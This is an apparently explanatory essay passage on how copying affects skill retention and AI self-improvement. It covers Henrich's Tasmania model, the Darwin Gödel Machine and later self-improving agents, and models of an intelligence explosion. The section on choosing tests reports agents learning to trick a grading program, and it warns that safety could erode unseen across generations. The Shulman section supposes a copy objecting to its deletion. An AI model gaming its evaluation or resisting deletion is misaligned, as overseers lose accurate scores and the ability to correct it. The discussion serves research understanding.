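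Henrich applied the model to Tasmania. People had walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, about 4,000 people lived there. Henrich estimated that this gave about 800 learners for a typical skill, after leaving out children, older people and one sex. The Tasmanians' toolkit had only about 24 items. Aboriginal people on the Australian mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including fishing nets, boomerangs and sewn bark canoes.

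The archaeological record also suggests decline. Seven thousand years ago, one site had three stone tools for every bone tool. Three thousand years later it had 15, and by about 3,500 years ago bone tools had disappeared. Meanwhile the Tasmanians' stone tools gradually improved, as the model predicts for simpler skills. Henrich considered whether the Tasmanians had stopped needing the missing tools, but the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similarly cold, wet climate, used bows, nets, barbed spears and fitted clothing. They were also more numerous and had contact with larger groups to the north.

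### Objections to the model

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) disputes both Henrich's model and the historical evidence. The model assumes that learners identify and copy the most skilled person. In simulations where people copied the most common behaviour, or only their parents, population size made no difference to skill. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents. Henrich had anticipated part of this objection and shown that the critical population stays the same if learners copy their parents some of the time and the most skilled person otherwise. But this still requires at least some learners to seek out the most skilled person.

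Vaesen and colleagues also argued that a group with fewer gifted learners could practise longer, or keep using a tool that it now made less well. They said that bone points were the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one took a few simple actions, such as breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder to make. On this account, they gave up an easy skill and kept difficult ones, the opposite of what the model predicts.

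Vaesen and colleagues also reviewed eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex culture. Only two found that larger populations had more complex tools, and neither accounted for specialisation, which tends to be greater in larger societies.

### Experiments with groups

Laboratory experiments give mixed results too. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players watched demonstrations of how to make an arrowhead and a fishing net. The net was harder to make but earned more. After each attempt, they could see the others' scores and study one of their designs. Derex's team concluded that players in larger groups kept up more complex skills. Nature reported this study and another from the same year as evidence that larger groups are better at maintaining and improving cultural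 knowledge. Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) noted that players in the earlier experiments could pick out the best performer and ignore everyone else. Fay and colleagues tested 543 students on folding paper planes. In chains of eight generations, each student studied every plane made by one, two or four students from the previous generation. With one plane to study, flight distance improved by 1.21 metres from the first generation to the last. With two it hardly changed (+0.22 metres), and with four it fell slightly (−0.23 metres). The larger groups started with more varied planes, and their best plane flew further, but students who saw more planes copied them less accurately.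 Fay and colleagues suspected that the extra planes overloaded the students' working memory. These results fit Henrich's model better than they seem to, since the model also depends on learners finding the best example and concentrating on it.

### Why exact copies do not fade

Whether or not Henrich's model explains what happened in Tasmania, it does not apply to a file of weights. The file can be copied exactly and checked with a checksum, so α and β are both zero, and the change in skill is zero for any *N*. A single stored file preserves an AI system's abilities as well as a million running instances would, even if nobody uses them. Exact copies also cannot improve under Henrich's model, because improvement comes from learners who accidentally do better than the person they copied.

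A file is also lost more suddenly than a human skill. In Henrich's model, a skill fades over many generations, and people could notice the decline and practise more. A file stays intact until something deletes the last copy. Its safety depends on how many independent places hold it, which may be only one even when thousands of instances are running.

The human parallel fits better where copies pass on experience through summaries. Each summary leaves something out, so α is no longer zero, and a method that an agent has worked out could fade over a long series of sessions. Under Henrich's model, it should help to run several series at once and continue from the best, provided somebody can tell which is best. An operator can also do what the Tasmanians could not and keep the original record alongside the summaries, so that a later instance that finds a gap can look up what an earlier one did.

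## Whether copying leads to self-improvement

An exact copy is never better than its original, so copies can improve only if someone or something changes them. The fifth premise is that a group of copies can improve its own design, and that each better design makes the next improvement easier to find. Experiments since 2025 support the claim that AI agents can improve their own code by testing changes on copies of themselves. There is much less evidence that such improvements make progress speed up. Whether they do depends largely on how quickly AI research gets harder.

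### Trying changes on copies

A system that edits its only running version risks damaging the ability it needs to undo a bad edit. It can instead copy itself, edit the copy, give both versions the same tests and keep whichever does better. Because the two versions differ only in the edit, any consistent difference in their results must come from it. By contrast, a school that compares two teaching methods has to use different pupils, who differ in many other ways.

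Many copies can test many changes at once, but the benefit of adding more copies soon shrinks. Suppose the effects of random changes follow a bell curve centred on zero. The best of 100 changes will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9, so a hundred times as many copies find a change only about one and a half times as good. Two rounds of 100, with the second starting from the winner of the first, would gain about 5 if the effects add up. Testing in rounds therefore works much better than testing everything at once, but each round has to wait for the one before.

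Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), applied the idea to emulations, programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. He argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that an operator could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. This might multiply output severalfold, but only once, whereas experiments on copies could keep raising it. The operator could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, build the next generation from the best, and delete the rest to free the hardware.

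The operator could also alter the emulation's software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most of these alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so the operator would have to delete the failures. A copy that cared about its own survival would object. Most of the essay is therefore about what Shulman called superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion to further shared aims. Shulman expected them to outcompete other emulations, but warned that competition could push them into changes that raised productivity at the risk of insanity or altered values.

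Holden Karnofsky later made a similar suggestion in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. In it, simulated people copy themselves hundreds of times, try different ways to solve a problem or learn a skill, and then make many copies of whoever did best.

Nobody can yet emulate a human brain. AI agents are easier to experiment on because much of what they do depends on ordinary computer code.

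### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Goedel Machines*, a 2003 paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite would be beneficial. In practice, nobody can prove that a change will improve an agent that runs on a language model. For example, a new tool for running tests might help one model and hinder another.

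The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with an experiment. It started with one programming agent, which consisted of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a small program around it called a scaffold. The scaffold contains the agent's instructions and tools and determines what the agent does with the model's answers. The first scaffold had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system could rewrite the scaffold but not the model's weights.

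In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reads records of its own test results, proposes a feature to add and writes it into a copy of its code. The new agent then attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to another 140. Any agent that still works joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. When choosing the next parent, the system favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked.

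After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in software projects, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the new features were ones a human developer might have added. Agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a single passage instead of rewriting the file, and make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

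Two comparison runs help to explain the rise. In one, the original agent did all the editing, so an agent's improvements never made it a better editor. Scores rose early and then levelled off. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest working version, so a poor edit made further progress harder. In the full run, the best agent had ancestors that scored below their parents, much as harmful mutations in Avida sometimes led to a complex function. Deleting every copy that scored below its parent would have ended that line. Shulman's plan therefore needs a small change. An operator can stop running the weaker copies but keep their files, which takes few resources.

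The improvements also carried over to another model and another benchmark. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best scaffold, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 19.0% in the original scaffold. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. But one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the system could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, which people had written.

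### Later self-improving agents

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems that change the method. The Huxley-Gödel Machine keeps the archive but judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, so it can favour an agent that scores poorly but has strong descendants. Live-SWE-Agent keeps no archive and rewrites its own tools while it works on a task.

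Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, used the archive to give agents better evidence about why they fail. Earlier systems usually showed an agent one of its failures and asked it to fix the cause, but a single failure may have many possible causes. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show an agent its results on two tasks, to look for a weakness common to both, or show it how a copy from another line of descent handled the same task. If that copy succeeded, the differences between the two attempts narrow down what went wrong. By changing only the scaffold, the system raised a Qwen model with 35 billion weights from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot. The same scaffold with the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9%.

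These systems could not change the instructions that told an agent how to look for improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made those instructions editable too. Its agents added a permanent memory and a way to track their own performance, and some of these additions carried over to new subjects. Agents that had practised reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots were then better at producing agents to grade Olympiad mathematics. Nearly all of this benefit came from the part of the agent that makes improvements, not the part that does the task.

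This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the fifth premise, because the improvements made the system better at improving. But Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating progress. They used a fixed set of tasks and a model whose weights stayed the same. Better scaffolding can bring out more of what a model can do, but the model eventually limits the gains. The benchmark also limits them, since an agent that already solves 93% of it can gain at most 7 more points.

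### Choosing the right test

All these systems keep whatever scores well, so the score has to measure what their developers want. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that writes better code will also be better at rewriting itself. This is reasonable, since an agent rewrites itself by programming. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that the assumption would fail for an agent tested on poetry, because writing better poems would not help it edit its code.

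Chance can also mislead the system. If 80 agents could each solve exactly half of a large set of tasks, their scores on a sample of 60 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, and the best would probably score around 66%. The system would select that agent even though it was no better than the others. The rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench is too large for chance to explain, and the best agents were tested on more tasks. But when real improvements are small, a system that tests more copies needs longer tests to find them.

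A flawed test does more harm when the highest scorers are copied, because each round of selection rewards the flaw again. In the Google DeepMind experiment described earlier, 100 agents learned to trick a grading program. They would have counted as a great advance under a rule that copied the highest scorers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues similarly warn that qualities the test leaves out, such as safety, could get worse from one generation to the next without affecting the score.

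Genewein and colleagues call the difficulty of judging improvements the Evaluation Problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. Automatic checks exist for code and formal proofs, but nobody has a fast, reliable test of general intelligence, especially for a system more capable than its examiners. Running more copies makes the problem worse because they produce candidate improvements faster than anyone can judge them.

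### The Duplicator

Even with a perfect test, a system might improve a few times and then slow down. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted instead that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines, which would design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion." Karnofsky's essay *The Duplicator* explains more clearly how copying could cause something similar. It is about a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of people.

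The argument is about economic growth. People have ideas, ideas raise output, and for most of history higher output let people feed more children, who grew up to have more ideas. Growth in such an economy speeds up. Karnofsky thinks this pattern roughly fits the past 5,000 years, though researchers dispute it. In the last few centuries, richer people began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people, and growth settled at a steady rate.

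The Duplicator would restore the link, because an economy could immediately turn extra output into extra adults. In Karnofsky's example, 100 people produce 100 units of goods, every 10 units pay for one new copy, and the people's ideas raise productivity by 5% in the first year. As the population grows, ideas arrive faster. The numbers rise slowly at first but eventually become too large for Karnofsky's spreadsheet to display. If the population instead grows at a constant rate, the spreadsheet runs for about 1,000 years without that problem.

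Chips limit the number of AI copies as food limits the number of people. If better software halves the computation each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies, which can look for further improvements. No one has to build another chip, so this could happen much faster than economic growth. Karnofsky adds in a footnote that if ideas get harder to find, this requires the population to grow faster than the difficulty does.

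### A model of compounding progress

This condition can be made exact with a standard equation from the economics of innovation, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, *N* the number of copies doing AI research, and *g* the rate at which *A* grows. Then

*g* = θ *N*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>,

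where θ is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up as more copies work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many copies make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, the pace grows with the square root of the number of copies, so 100 times as many copies make progress 10 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter", because it is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. Work that has to happen in sequence also lowers λ, as Amdahl's law suggests. Using identical copies may lower it too, because they tend to have the same ideas and miss the same mistakes.

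The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as *A* grows. At β = 0, they get no harder. At β = 0.4, each doubling of *A* slows the same team by 24%, and at β = 0.7 by 38%.

If the amount of compute is fixed, the number of copies rises in proportion to efficiency, so *N* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Substituting this into the equation gives

*g* = *c A*<sup>λ − β</sup>,

with *c* = θ*k*<sup>λ</sup>. Everything now depends on whether λ is larger than β. If it is, each improvement adds more research effort than it uses up in added difficulty, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. Researchers often express this as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, and ask whether *r* is greater than 1.

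The table shows the pace of progress for λ = 0.5 as software becomes more efficient, with the starting pace set to 1.

| Software efficiency, and number of copies | Pace if β = 0.4 | Pace if β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| 100 times | 1.58 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 times | 2.51 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 times | 3.98 | 0.06 |

In the third row, 100 times as many copies would make progress 10 times as fast if ideas stayed equally easy to find. At β = 0.4, ideas become 6.3 times as hard to find, so progress is only 1.58 times the original pace. At β = 0.7, they become 25 times as hard to find, and progress slows to 0.40 times the original pace.

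At β = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency takes 93% as long as the one before. If the first took a year, all the later ones together would take about 14 more years, and efficiency would then be infinite. Infinite efficiency is impossible, so at least one of the model's assumptions must fail before then. At β = 0.7, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

Replacing human researchers with copies could produce a large burst of progress even if λ is below β. Suppose a developer starts with 100 times as much research effort as its human staff could supply, λ is 0.5, β is 0.7, and efficiency had been tripling every year. Progress would jump to ten times its old pace, then gradually return to it over about four years. In that time, the developer would make ten and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace. Critics of an intelligence explosion could therefore be right about the long run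 even if the first few years were very disruptive.

### What the estimates say

Estimates of λ and β vary widely by field. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 and 2.4 for technology as a whole. For software, *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, takes a ratio of 1.25 from research by Ege Erdil and colleagues on areas such as computer vision and computer chess. In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the ratio for three areas of AI research at between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues averaged their results.

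| Field | λ | β | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technology | 0.75 | 2.4 | 0.31 |
| Software in general | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.25 |
| AI research | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 |

Chan and colleagues used the last row to estimate how fast progress could accelerate once AI did all the research. With λ − β = 0.39, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the previous one. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the current rate, so progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

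That speed depends heavily on λ being 1.40. A value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ were 0.5 and β were reduced in proportion, their ratio *r* would still be 1.39, so progress would still accelerate, but reaching the tenfold pace would take about 44 months instead of 17.

The ratio is also uncertain. The 90% ranges for Ho and Whitfill's three areas run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the ranges include values below 1. The researchers measured research effort by counting people who had published papers, which is a rough measure. Computing power also grew quickly in the years they studied, so some of the progress they credited to researchers may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training,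 and including them would raise the ratio.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought tried to allow for such uncertainties in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They estimated about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into less than one. Their model also includes the initial speed-up from automation, diminishing returns to parallel work, and how far software is from its limits. In an earlier Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson and Daniel Eth concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

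*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, is more cautious. It uses the same equation but calls the evidence on software "not conclusive". It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher estimated a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

### Experiments need chips

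The simple model treats research as thinking alone, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests use a lot of compute. By one estimate, about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and most of the rest went into experiments. A million copies might propose a million changes to a model's design, but the developer could test only as many as its chips allowed, and running the copies would take up some of those chips.

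*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, calculates how much a shortage of chips matters. If researchers can make up for it, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully, the condition for acceleration is still λ > β. If chips and researchers each account for half of research effort, 100 times as many copies provide only 10 times the effort, and the condition becomes λ/2 > β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, progress would then slow down. If researchers can hardly make up for missing chips at all, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find.

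Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which case applies by studying how AI companies had divided their spending. Researchers could replace compute fairly well in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in the other, which assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

One reply is that better algorithms also let experiments use less compute. Eth and Davidson argue that this could let experiments and training runs speed up together. Chan and colleagues note that this doesn't solve the problem if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, because those runs grow as algorithms improve. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from much smaller tests, but nobody knows how far these predictions will hold.

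### Ideas get harder to find

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that research was becoming less productive in many fields, including agriculture, medicine and computer chips. The chip industry needed more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

This is strong evidence that β is above zero, but whether progress accelerates depends on how β compares with λ. Over the four decades of the chip study, transistor numbers doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times. If each doubling of chip performance had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply. That didn't happen because chips don't do research, but copies of an AI system do, so progress could still accelerate in a field where ideas get harder to find. The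 comparison somewhat overstates the return to extra researchers, because Bloom's team measured all research spending, including equipment.

The philosopher David Thorstad raised a broader objection in 2024. An intelligence explosion requires progress to accelerate for a long time, and Thorstad argued that supporters of the idea have given too little reason to expect this, since ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks appear and physical limits apply. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained acceleration is a strong assumption. They note that growth in natural systems usually levels off long before it becomes infinite.

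Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1, but argue that a large effect doesn't need endless acceleration. On their figures, progress reaches ten times its present pace after about eight and a half doublings, which would make software roughly 360 times as efficient. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the compute needed to match the older model GPT-2 on a basic measure of its training fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. A further 360-fold gain is not obviously out of reach, then, but nobody knows where the limit is.

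### Waiting for people and for training runs

Copies may also be unable to do some of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability* separates two kinds of progress. More efficient software lets a developer run more copies, while more capable software reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. By Amdahl's law, if people must still do a tenth of the work, no number of copies can make research more than ten times as fast. Removing that limit would take a more capable system, which copying does not produce.

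Training also takes time, and a large run can last three months or more. The developer learns little about the new model until the run is well under way. If a new generation takes six months, including three for training, even instant research would only double the pace. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, as Cursor does with Composer every few hours, but it is unclear how much progress they can make this way.

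AI might also speed up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose training requires two processes, only one of which AI can make more efficient. If each uses half the compute, even cutting one process's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. Progress would surge and then stall until AI could improve the other process. Similarly, AI systems might get much better at the easily checked work of AI research without getting much better at most other jobs.

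### Progress by late 2026

AI now does a large share of the work in AI companies. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In other reports that Cunningham and colleagues collected, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff put the figure at about four. The productivity figures are workers' own estimates, and writing code faster speeds up research only to the extent that coding was slowing it down.

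Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself. They measured AI ability on an index maintained by the research group Epoch AI, on which one more point takes roughly a 15% gain in the efficiency of AI software. They also estimate that a given percentage increase in research effort has produced about the same percentage increase in efficiency. For progress to accelerate by itself, each extra point must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain since coding agents arrived is about 9% per point, which is too low but seems to be rising. The estimate relies on rough figures, partly because companies publish little about how they divide their research spending.

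Chan and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of this work, also judge that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

Companies' reports of how widely they use AI don't show whether copying leads to self-improvement. According to Chan and colleagues, Google reports using AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas, but this doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If research keeps getting harder, a company needs increasing effort to maintain its pace, and AI may be providing much of that effort. AI also still has gaps as a researcher. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's own debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

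Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the stage AI had reached in late 2025 as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", according to the Scientific American article *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* By late 2026, AI was improving many more parts of the next AI, but there was still no clear evidence that this was accelerating progress.

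### Code, data and cooperation

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three routes by which AI systems could improve themselves, each with a parallel in human history. Copying helps with each route in a different way.

The first is code, which they compare to genetic evolution. An AI system can help design better training methods, model structures or chips. Copies let it try many designs at once without risking its current one, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. This route was slow in human evolution, but software can change its own design in minutes. It also requires the most testing, because a new design can only be judged by its results, and a new kind of model may need a long training run before it produces any.

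The data that copies produce is analogous to human culture. It includes proofs, programs, notes and records of what worked, which other copies can use or developers can turn into training material. A thousand copies can produce a thousand times as much as one, but like any generated training text, their output helps the next model only if it contains something new or has passed a reliable check. AlphaZero improved this way by training on games it played against itself, without any change to its design.

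The third route, cooperation, depends on copying most directly. In human societies, specialists do their jobs more efficiently, which frees resources to support more people and new specialities. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt for food, even with access to every earlier scientific text. For AI systems, the freed resource would be compute. If a group of specialists could do its old work on half the chips, it could use the other half to run copies in new roles, and some of those copies might save more compute.

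That cycle requires specialisation to reduce the compute each job uses. A group that finishes sooner only because it has more members uses as much compute as before, or more if its members have to coordinate, so it has none left over to reinvest.
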